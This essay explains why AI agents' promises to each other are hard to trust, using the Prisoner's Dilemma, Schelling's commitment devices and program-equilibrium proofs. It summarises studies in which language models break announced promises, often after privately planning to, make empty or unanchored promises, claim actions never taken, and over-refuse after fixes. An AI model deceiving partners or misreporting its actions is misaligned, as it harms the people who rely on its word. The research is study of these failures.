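# Credible commitments among AI agents, and what it would take to select out the unreliable ones

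## Why a promise between AI agents is hard to believe

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks with little supervision for a person or organisation, called its principal. As principals hand over more of their buying, trading and negotiating, their agents come to deal with other principals' agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when agents interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expected such dealings to become common. Many of these dealings can benefit both sides, provided that each can rely on the other's promises.

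Suppose two purchasing agents work for different manufacturers. Each manufacturer owns a pallet of components that it has little use for but the other needs, so each pallet is worth $1,000 to its owner and $2,000 to the other firm. The agents agree to swap. Both must send their shipping orders the same evening, before either can see what the other has done. If both ship, each firm ends up with goods worth $2,000. If neither ships, each keeps its own pallet, worth $1,000. If only one ships, its firm ends up with nothing, and the other firm has both pallets, worth $3,000 to it.

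This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two arrested accomplices. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also presents it as an exchange of caps between two people, with the same structure as the swap of pallets. Shipping is called cooperation, and keeping is called defection. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

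| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets 1 more by defecting in either case, so defection is A's dominant choice, and because the game is symmetric, it is B's too. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

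### What a promise would have to do

Suppose the agents exchange messages first, and A writes "I will cooperate." The message doesn't change the payoffs in the table. B has little reason to treat it as evidence, because an agent that planned to keep its pallet would send the same message in the hope of getting its principal 3 instead of 1. Even if B is certain that A will ship, B still does better by keeping its own pallet, which gets its principal 3 instead of 2. Making a plain promise more convincing therefore would not make the swap happen.

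Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) explain in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that better understanding and communication would not help, because both players already know everything about the game. A conditional commitment to cooperate if and only if the other player does would help. If A has made one and B believes it, B can no longer get 3. B gets 2 if it ships and 1 if it keeps, so it ships. In a reciprocal commitment, each player makes this conditional commitment to the other.

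Let *p* be B's estimate of the probability that A will honour its conditional promise, and assume that A otherwise defects whatever B does. If B ships, it gets 2 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an expected payoff of 2*p*. If B keeps its pallet, it gets 1 either way. So B should ship when *p* is greater than one half. This threshold rises as the gain from trade shrinks: if the other firm's pallet were worth only 1.25, B would need to be more than 80 per cent sure.

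A's promise is also hard to keep, because it depends on what B does that same evening, which A cannot see. A must either predict B's decision or rely on something outside both agents to link the two shipping orders. Much therefore depends on transparency, which is how much one agent can learn, before acting, about how another will decide.

A commitment is one agent's promise to another to act in a certain way, often on a condition. It is credible when others have good reason to expect the agent to keep it. Hammond and colleagues define both words somewhat differently. They say an actor has made a commitment only if it has bound itself, so that it cannot back out or would lose something by doing so, and that the commitment is credible if others believe in it. But agents make many promises that don't bind them, and a partner's belief can be mistaken. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar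 AI scenarios* takes accuracy into account by defining commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others a picture of its future behaviour that matches the agent's own picture.

### Tying one's own hands

The dilemma remains even if the agents take turns. Suppose A ships first and B decides once the pallet has arrived. B has promised to ship in return, but by then shipping would earn it 2 and keeping would earn it 3, so it keeps. A can foresee this, so A does not ship either.

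Game theorists analyse such cases by working backwards from the last decision. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. This requirement rules out plans that rest on threats or promises that a player would not carry out. In a textbook example, an established firm threatens a price war against any newcomer. If the newcomer believes the threat and stays out, neither firm gains by changing its plan, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But if the newcomer did enter, the established firm would earn 3 from fighting and 6 from accepting it. The firm would therefore not fight, so the pair of plans is not subgame perfect. B's promise to ship after the fact has the same defect.

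B can make its promise believable by making its own options worse. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic in the 1950s, and the announcement of his 2005 Nobel Prize singled it out. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is the limit convinces nobody. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He now has a real reason to refuse a higher price, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

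The same move makes the swap work. Before A ships, B can arrange to forfeit 1.5 if it receives A's pallet and keeps its own. Cheating then brings B 1.5 instead of 3, while shipping still brings 2. A can see that B will now ship, so A ships too. B ends up with 2 instead of 1 because it gave up an option, and it never has to forfeit the 1.5.

Schelling argued that a commitment works only if the other side can see it and it is hard to undo. If the other side can't see it, the party that made it has given up flexibility without gaining anything. In his house-sale example, the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, which would reopen the bargaining. A party can also pledge its reputation, but only if outsiders learn both what it promised and what it did. Schelling's main subject was how to get the larger share of a bargain, and binding oneself is as useful for making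 threats as for making promises. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, which penalise going back on a commitment, from "hard" ones, which remove the option. They add that a conditional commitment is usually much harder for one party to construct alone than an unconditional one, because the party has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

Firms that expect to trade again have another reason to ship. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times, and the pair did not always defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash replied that the result was not evidence against defecting in a single round. When the game repeats, players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. An agent can treat a partner according to how the partner treated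 it (direct reciprocity) or how the partner treated others (indirect reciprocity). Indirect reciprocity requires access to the partner's reputation, a record of its past conduct.

### Agents as promisors

People and firms make their promises believable with things that an AI agent may lack, such as an address, a bank account and a name they cannot easily replace. An agent can run from anywhere, and whoever deploys it can easily create or delete it, which is one reason Hammond and colleagues expect agents to receive little trust by default. A developer can also run very many instances of one model, and when one of them breaks a promise, it is not obvious what a partner should conclude about the rest. An operator can wipe an agent's memory, or change its instructions or underlying model, after the agent makes a promise and before it is due to keep it.

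Yet software also allows assurances that no human can give. Another agent could, in theory, read an agent's code before dealing with it. If the code is unreadable, a partner might run the same agent on test cases and watch what it does. Hammond and colleagues mention an agent that commits itself to erasing confidential information once a deal is over, which a person could not do because people cannot forget at will.

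People disagree about how much of this openness would survive in real systems. Leskelä says early writers on the subject imagined elegant AI systems whose source code would reveal their intentions. Systems produced by large-scale training may instead be as opaque as brains. Humans share an evolutionary history and have strong adaptations for living together, so they could be better at credible honesty than AI systems that different developers have trained in different ways.

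Dafoe and colleagues expect machine agents often to act on behalf of particular humans, so a partner has to consider the human, or principal, as well as the machine. Schelling saw an advantage in using a representative whose instructions nobody can change in time and the other side can see, because such a representative holds a firm position. But a principal can often change a software agent's instructions in a moment, and may claim to run one kind of agent while running another. A principal could also choose an agent whose goals differ from its own. A company, for example, might appoint a manager to keep it in a market rather than to maximise profit, and that manager would respond differently to a rival's threats. But as Leskelä notes, drawing on earlier work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, this helps only if the appointment is itself credible.

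### Many agents or one

Whether promises between AI agents matter depends on what kind of AI future one has in mind. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) distinguishes "AI monotheism" from "AI polytheism". In the monotheist picture, one system improves itself until it outclasses all the others and takes control. What happens next depends on that system's values, and it doesn't need anyone's promises. In the polytheist picture, many AI systems compete, and none can dictate to the rest. An ecology of agents fits this second picture, because it is a population of many separately owned agents that deal with one another and whose shares of the population change over time.

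Millidge doubts the blogger Scott Alexander's bleak view that, because AI systems can multiply very fast and resources run short, competition will eliminate anything that does not help an agent survive and spread. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. Part of the explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. The more a species spreads, the more others gain by specialising against it. Millidge also argues that cooperation is a strong competitive strategy, because a group that holds together beats individuals who fight alone. Anger and envy are then useful too, for punishing those who cheat and resisting those who grow too powerful.

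Millidge lists six conditions that this kind of cooperation needs. Agents must have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. Their dealings must be positive-sum, so that there is a joint gain to divide. They need some means of preventing defection and deception. They need memory and reputation, because an agent has no reason to cooperate with a stranger it will meet only once. They need enough communication to reach agreements. Finally, their computing power must be limited. An agent that cannot work out, case by case, whether cheating would benefit it must fall back on general rules such as a ban on stealing, and Millidge thinks that human values are largely rules of this sort.

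He does not claim that AI agents will meet all six. Gaps in power could become very large, although an agent would need far more power to exceed all the others combined than to exceed any one of them. A system whose only goal is paperclips and another whose only goal is staplers would have less to trade than humans, who want many things. Agents that can merge are no longer the separate parties that game theory assumes. An agent with enough computing power might dispense with rules and keep calculating the best time to defect, though he adds that the answer may be never. In other respects, he expects AI systems to find cooperation easier than humans do, because they could share internal states directly, remember for longer and monitor each other's reasoning.

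Some commenters on the transcript objected that a cooperative society of machines might have no place for humans. That objection is about who benefits from the cooperation, not whether the agents could come to rely on one another's word. A list of favourable conditions isn't enough to support a hopeful answer to the second question.

### The hopeful argument

An unreliable agent is one whose commitments are poor evidence of what it will do, whether because it can't keep them, behaves inconsistently, acts in bad faith or understands the promise differently. The hope is that if reliable agents can find one another and share the gains from cooperation, unreliable ones will become rarer without outside intervention, until most promises in the population deserve belief. This argument has five premises.

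1. No agent can do without the others, and cooperation pays. In the example, neither manufacturer can seize the other's pallet, and a completed swap is worth 2 to each against 1 for standing alone. This premise takes in Millidge's conditions of roughly equal power and positive-sum dealings.

2. Agents can know well enough what others will do, or can bind them. "Well enough" has a definite meaning in the example: better than even odds that the partner will honour a conditional promise. The knowledge might come from inspecting the partner or from its record. Failing that, a binding device, meaning an arrangement outside the agent such as a deposit or a contract, could enforce the promise or make breaking it costly.

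3. That knowledge stays attached to the right agent. A record of a hundred honest swaps is useful only if the agent that turns up for the next one is, in the respects that matter, the agent that earned it. Nor must a cheat be able to drop a bad record and come back under a new name. Millidge's condition of memory and reputation takes lasting identities of this kind for granted.

4. Breaking commitments costs an agent more than it gains, so its share of the population shrinks. An agent that others refuse to deal with is left with its own pallet, worth 1, while reliable pairs earn 2 each. An agent that cheats a trusting partner earns 3. The premise is that over many dealings the losses outweigh the gains, and that the difference reaches the people who decide which agents exist. Hammond and colleagues point to the speed at which users adopt and discard agents, and at which developers produce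 and replace them, as crucial to how such a population develops.

5. What replaces the unreliable agent is reliable, and does not merely look so. Partners and principals can reward only the conduct that they are able to observe. Leskelä describes how the two might come apart: where the stakes grow over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they would do once the stakes are high enough. The fifth premise requires that the agents that prosper would also keep a promise when breaking it had become worth their while.

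## What makes an agent unreliable

Suppose the evening of the swap passes and B's pallet never leaves the warehouse. A sees only that the pallet has not arrived, but at least four different things could have gone wrong:

- B could not do what it promised. Perhaps it had no access to the warehouse's order system, or nothing was going to start it running again that evening.
- B could do it, but not dependably. Out of ten identical runs, it places the order correctly in nine and enters the wrong date in the tenth.
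- B could do it and chose not to, because keeping its pallet would earn its principal 3 instead of 2.
- A and B understood the promise differently. A took "I will ship" as binding, while B treated it as an opening position that either side could still revise.

B may also fail because its operator has replaced it since it gave its word, which raises the separate question of who was bound.

The cause of B's unreliability doesn't affect A's decision about a single swap. All four causes lower the probability that B will honour its promise, and A should ship only if that probability is above one half. The cause does affect which remedies would raise the probability. A penalty, such as the 1.5 that B could arrange to forfeit, changes which option is best for B, so it directly influences an agent that chooses to cheat. It can't give B access to the order system or stop B from entering the wrong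 date. In those cases it influences only B's principal, who pays for each failure and so has a reason to buy better engineering or to stop B from making such promises. When the cause is a misunderstanding, the two sides must agree on what counts as a breach before anyone can fairly collect a penalty, so clearer terms would probably help more than a larger deposit.

Engineering failures quickly become more likely as a task gets longer. Suppose that keeping a promise takes 50 steps, that B gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and that one wrong step spoils the delivery. B then keeps its promise with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, so it breaks its promises more often than an agent that cheats a third of the time, even though B is honest. At 69 steps the probability drops below one half, and A should stop shipping. If both sides need 50 steps, the chance that both deliver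 is only 37 per cent. To keep 99 per cent of its 50-step promises, an agent would have to cut its errors to about one step in 5,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never catches and fixes one, so agents that check their own work would do better.

### Promises the agent cannot keep

A chatbot that answers "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to act until the user writes again. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises of this kind in *Empty Commitments*. They write a commitment as a tuple ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, in which a debtor x owes a creditor y the action α once a condition φ holds, within a time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. In the swap, once A places its shipping order (φ), debtor B owes creditor A a shipping order of its own (α) that evening (δ), unless A agrees to call off the deal (ρ).

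A commitment is feasible if the agent's tools and running times allow it to carry out the action α within time δ once the condition φ holds. Otherwise it is empty, for example because no tool performs the action, the agent will not be running at the right time, or the action belongs to a third party whom the agent cannot instruct. A feasible commitment must also be anchored: before ending its turn, the agent must call a tool that will carry out the commitment. If an agent has a scheduler and says "I'll remind you at 9" but never sets the reminder, its commitment is feasible but unanchored.

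This definition covers only half of what a reciprocal commitment needs. An agent that ships no matter what its partner does satisfies "I will ship if you do", but its partner can then keep both pallets.

Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests, such as a request for a reminder to pay the rent, to four openly available models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They varied the tools across five setups. A response failed if it contained an empty promise or an unanchored one, or if it claimed that the agent had already done something it had not done. These are the failure rates when the prompt did not explain when the agent would run or what it would remember:

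| Setup | What the agent had | Failed responses |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | No tools | 45.9% |
| C1 | Basic tools such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| C2 | Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| C3 | Basic tools and memory across sessions | 28.8% |
| C4 | Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4 per cent of responses in the setup without tools. It mostly told users that it couldn't do what they asked. But the researchers also used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge every response, including its own, so this figure is less reliable than the others.

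The 45.9 per cent is probably too high, because human annotators found that the automatic checker sometimes classed an honest refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise. The researchers put the rate at 31.5 per cent or more after removing those false alarms, without adding any failures that the checker missed. The overall rate also depends on the mix of requests. Without tools, the models failed on 51.7 per cent of requests that the researchers wrote from templates, 26.2 per cent of those taken from real voice-assistant commands and 12 per cent of those from customer support.

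The researchers tried three fixes: telling the model the facts about when it runs and what it remembers, giving it a card of instructions on which tool to call and what never to promise, and running the checker on each reply and having the model rewrite any that failed. Each fix can also cause over-refusal, in which the model declines something it could have done. The table gives changes in percentage points.

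| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruction card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

None of the three got the models to use the scheduler for every promise that needed it. They worked mainly by getting the models to promise less. A penalty for broken promises might well have the same effect, and an agent that turns down swaps it could have completed loses the gains from trade, just as an agent that nobody trusts does.

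The creditors in this experiment were human users, not other agents, and each exchange lasted a single turn, but the definition also applies to commitments between agents and to longer exchanges. Feasibility depends only on how the operator has set up the agent, so a partner that could see B's tools and running times could rule out an empty promise before relying on it.

### The same agent, a different result

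Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. An agent can therefore act differently on two runs of the same task. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

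Yagubyan compared the order of tool calls in each pair of runs. The score is 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, so identical sequences score 1. The average was 0.87. The details the models passed to the tools, such as dates, addresses and search terms, overlapped less, averaging 0.69. This second score was 0.72 for clear requests and 0.52 for deliberately vague ones.

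A model completed the task correctly 90.2 per cent of the time when its sequence of tools was steady, and 61.2 per cent of the time when the sequence varied more. Variation in the details had no detectable effect on success, mostly because the differences were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Such variation may matter more in a shipping promise, where the quantity, date and address are all details of this kind. The models were already fairly old when Yagubyan tested them, at a temperature of 1, the default for most providers.

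Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, reports six repeats of one benchmark at temperature zero. The number of correct answers still varied by up to 13 out of 1,540.

An agent can be consistent and still be unreliable. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs of four models, in which the models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per task. More consistent behaviour generally went with more correct answers, but not on the hardest tasks. Models behaved consistently on a hard task in 61 cases, and were wrong in 52 of them.

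*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's consistency from its success rate. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. This makes sense for a potential partner, because an agent that never delivers is easy to identify and avoid. An agent that delivers half the time is the hardest to judge from a short record.

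They also measure whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends measuring the whole course of a task, not only its result. It also warns that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A partner that knows only B's average failure rate could therefore overlook the failures that would harm it most.

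Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over two years, on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen much more. Their overall reliability score combines consistency with how well an agent copes with small changes in its task or tools and how well its confidence predicts its success. Greater capability therefore seems to help less with inconsistency than with empty promises, where the strongest model did far better than the small ones.

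### Promises the agent chooses to break

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, put nine models into six games, each played once in groups of three, four or five. The prompt told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. In the public goods game, for example, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half, and the players divide it equally. In a group of three, a player gets back only half a token for each one contributed, so a player always ends up with more tokens by contributing nothing.

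The models deviated from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average, with rates ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers sorted the deviations into four types by their effect on the model's own payoff and on the group, assuming everyone else kept their word. The last column shows how often models made each type of deviation when the game made it possible.

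| Type of deviation | Own payoff | Group's welfare | Opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Does not fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not rise | 19.3% |

Some of these broken promises would help the other players. In one fishing game, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. A model has announced a catch of two and the others four each, for a total of ten. If the model then catches only one, it saves the lake and everyone's catch, but the study counts this as a lie. The 56.6 per cent figure therefore measures how poorly the announcements predicted behaviour, and overstates how often the models harmed anyone.

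Because the researchers gave each possible announcement equally often, a model that ignored its announcement completely would deviate half the time in the three games with two options and five times out of six in the three games with six options. That averages 66.7 per cent, which is exactly what GPT-5-mini scored. GPT-5 deviated 83 per cent of the time in the public goods game, as a model would if it always contributed nothing. These models seem to have calculated the best move and given the announcement no weight. Qwen3-30B gave the announcement a good deal of weight and never deviated in the public goods game.

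One objection is that the models hadn't made these promises themselves. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations, and they argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. A later experiment gives this guess some support. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let three newer models write their own announcements in the same six games. In groups where every agent was the same model, the deviation rate averaged about 49 per cent across the 18 combinations of model and game. The models and set-up differ too much for a close comparison, but broken promises were still common when the models made the promises themselves.

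The objection that the models could break their announcements without penalty is harder to answer. They never met the other players again, and the prompt told them to maximise their payout. Game theory predicts frequent deviation under those conditions. The experiment shows how reliably models keep their word when only training holds them to it, and most of the nine were not very reliable. It can't show what they would do with a deposit at stake, but a penalty is most likely to work on models that follow their payoffs this closely.

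Choice and inconsistency are also hard to separate in practice. The researchers asked each model about each scenario five times and counted only its most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 92.7 per cent of scenarios, but Qwen3-30B did so in only 22.2 per cent. Qwen3-30B deviated least but was also the least predictable from one run to the next. A real partner would face the answer from a single run, not the most common of five.

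### Promises the two sides understand differently

*When Agents Lie* also tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick playing together in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing any earlier ones, and then chose its action in private. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

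The clearest results came from a game in which five diners split a restaurant bill. Each diner gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. The incentives are the same as in the pallet swap.

One Llama agent among four GPT agents earned an average of 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. These payoffs would result if the Llama agent ordered the cheap dish in about a third of the rounds with GPT and half of the rounds with Claude, while the others always ordered the expensive one. The gap appeared in the first round and remained after ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama acted as though the others' announcements were binding. GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk, the game theorists'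 term for messages that don't bind anyone or directly affect payoffs.

The payoff gaps are better established than this explanation. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the advantage reversed, and the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents. When one Llama agent announced first in a group with four Claude agents, its orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55 per cent of the time, while their orders matched its announcement 80 per cent of the time. Llama agents did not treat their own announcements as binding either, and in all-Llama groups they broke them 98.4 per cent of the time.

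Those all-Llama groups still did well, earning an average of 2.99 out of a possible 3 from full cooperation. The agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Their announcements in this game were nearly always false, but a partner that knew the pattern could almost always have used them to predict what the agents would order.

Groups that mixed Claude and GPT, by contrast, became reliable without cooperating more. At first, both models usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Within a few rounds they were honestly announcing the expensive dish, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they still earned 2 per round. This matters for the hopeful argument because an agent can keep a perfect record by promising only what it would have done anyway.

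Repeated play gave the agents both a reason and an opportunity to correct misunderstandings, but this was not enough in the groups with a lone Llama agent. Telling all the agents what an announcement was supposed to mean may be the easiest remedy available, but the paper leaves that test to future work.

### Whether the agents planned to break their word

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether models know that they are breaking a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations. About half never mentioned the announcement, and another 4 per cent mentioned it without acknowledging any change. About 30 per cent acknowledged the change in neutral language, such as "reconsidering". The remaining 16 per cent explicitly mentioned breaking a promise or reasoned strategically about it. The abstract says that most of the models broke promises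 without showing awareness of it, but in the detailed counts only four of the nine models failed to acknowledge the change in more than half of their deviations.

In *When Agents Lie*, by contrast, agents had privately planned most of their deviations. They wrote down one action, announced another, and then broke the announcement. This was true of more than 90 per cent of deviations in the games where agents broke their word most often, and of about 79 per cent across all the single-model groups. One exception was GPT-5.2, which had planned only 4.5 per cent of its deviations in a game where everyone loses heavily unless somebody volunteers to bear a cost.

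The results are compatible because the experiments looked for different things. In the first, the researchers supplied the false announcement, so the model had no chance to plan it. They then asked only for brief reasoning, and a model can leave the announcement out of a short explanation whether or not it affected the decision. In the second, each agent had to state what it intended to do and what it would tell the others, which invited it to consider giving two different answers. The agent then saw its plan again just before acting, which may have encouraged it to follow through. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

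The two experiments show that models can plan to break a promise when prompted to plan, and can disregard a promise supplied in the prompt. They don't show which is more common among agents in actual use. Rerunning the second experiment without the planning stage would show how much of the planning came from the prompt.

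## Agents that can read each other's programs

In the ten-round experiment by Shi and colleagues, the agents could not see each other's private plans. If each agent in the pallet swap could read the whole program that determines what the other will do, A might then be able to work out in advance whether B will ship, which A needs to know to keep its conditional promise.

Game theorists study this ideal case of transparency with a program game. Each manufacturer submits a program that reads the text of the other's program and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The manufacturers then get the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Every program must eventually stop and give an answer, and the text it reads must be the code that the other manufacturer actually runs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) identifies this perfectly reliable exchange of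 code as the most artificial feature of the set-up.

Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard analysed such games in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one, so it is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs rather than in the choice between cooperating and defecting. In the ordinary dilemma, a firm can switch to defection without changing what the other firm does, but in the program game the other firm's program can read the new program and respond to it.

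### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that uses this ability cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. A program can refer to its own full text without becoming infinitely long by using a standard programming technique called quining.

If both firms submit CliqueBot, both programs find a match and cooperate, so each firm gets 2. If B submits anything else, A's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects, so B gets at most 1. The same holds for A, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Two self-interested firms can therefore cooperate in a single swap, with no court, deposit or prospect of future trade.

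But the match must be exact. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to the code, which doesn't change what the program does but makes the original defect against the edited copy. A firm could give its program a list of acceptable texts, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

Barasz and colleagues compare an ecology of CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". If a population contains *m* equally common versions and agents meet at random, an agent meets its own version once in *m* dealings. It earns 2 in that dealing and 1 in each of the others, for an average of 1 + 1/*m*. With ten versions the average is 1.1, hardly more than the 1 that each agent would earn if all of them always defected. Even agents that run on the same model would usually fail the test, because their principals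 give them different instructions.

### Cooperating on proof

A cares about what B's program will do, not how its text looks. Barasz and colleagues therefore studied FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if one exists, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about the natural numbers. These axioms can be used to reason about programs because logicians can encode any program as a number and a claim about its output as a claim about numbers.

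FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate, so no program can exploit it as long as the axioms prove only true statements. It defects against a program that always defects and cooperates with one that always cooperates.

The outcome is harder to see when FairBot meets another FairBot. A's program cooperates if it can prove that B's will, and B's cooperates if it can prove that A's will. A proof seems to require A to prove that B proves that A proves, and so on without end, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of this question. After a few minutes of discussion, about 95 per cent guessed that the programs would defect.

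They do cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove, for some statement P, that "if P has a proof, then P is true." By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. The condition is more demanding than it looks, because a system that met it for every statement could prove everything, including falsehoods.

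FairBot's code meets the condition of Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate." If P has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and P is true. The formal system can prove this implication by analysing the code, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The theorem avoids the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. The argument has four steps:

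1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The formal system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has a proof. By combining this with Ψ itself, it can prove that both programs cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, then both FairBots find it and cooperate.
3. It follows from the first two steps that if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate. But this is exactly Ψ, so the argument so far is a proof of Ψ.
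4. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The formal system can carry out all four steps itself, so the proof is there for the programs to find.

An equilibrium also requires that no other program would do better, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats as a separate part of the proof. This condition holds here because no program can exploit FairBot. A firm could earn 3 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens, so 2 is the most any program can earn against it.

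The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, so adding a comment to one of them doesn't prevent cooperation. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, as do some that rely on different axioms.

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use the same reasoning. Two firms would inspect each other's policies and staff to confirm that each is disposed to cooperate once it knows the other will. They would then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Both firms could read the statement and see that it was well founded, which would make the prediction self-fulfilling even though the statement enforced nothing.

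### Limits on the length of proofs

FairBot can't be run as a program, because no algorithm can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. Andrew Critch and colleagues use a version that can run, DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks every proof up to *k* characters long and defects if none proves that the other agent will cooperate. Critch had already proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two DupocBots cooperate when *k* is large enough.

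If *k* is too small, a DupocBot can't prove even obvious facts. No useful proof fits into ten characters, so a DupocBot with that limit would defect against everyone. A large *k* can make the search very slow, because the time needed to go through all possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs can search in any order, and that if both try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. One problem they left open is whether a practical version could run on an ordinary computer, with two programs that differ in their details.

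DupocBot also defects against a partner that would have cooperated but whose code is too complicated to analyse within the limit. This would give developers a reason to write agents that others can check. Critch and colleagues leave open what conditions would make a population containing DupocBots evolve towards agents that all reward verifiable cooperation.

The theory can allow for some randomness. In one variant, a program looks for a proof that its partner will cooperate with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. When two of these programs meet, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 98 per cent if *q* is 99 per cent. The randomness here is deliberate, but the same calculation should apply to an agent that makes occasional mistakes, though only if its partner can prove how rare they are.

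### Giving the benefit of the doubt

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses DupocBot's rule. It cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof that its partner will defect. When *k* is large, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot and never takes advantage of a partner that cooperates. If a short enough proof exists that both will defect, both find it and defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof does exist.

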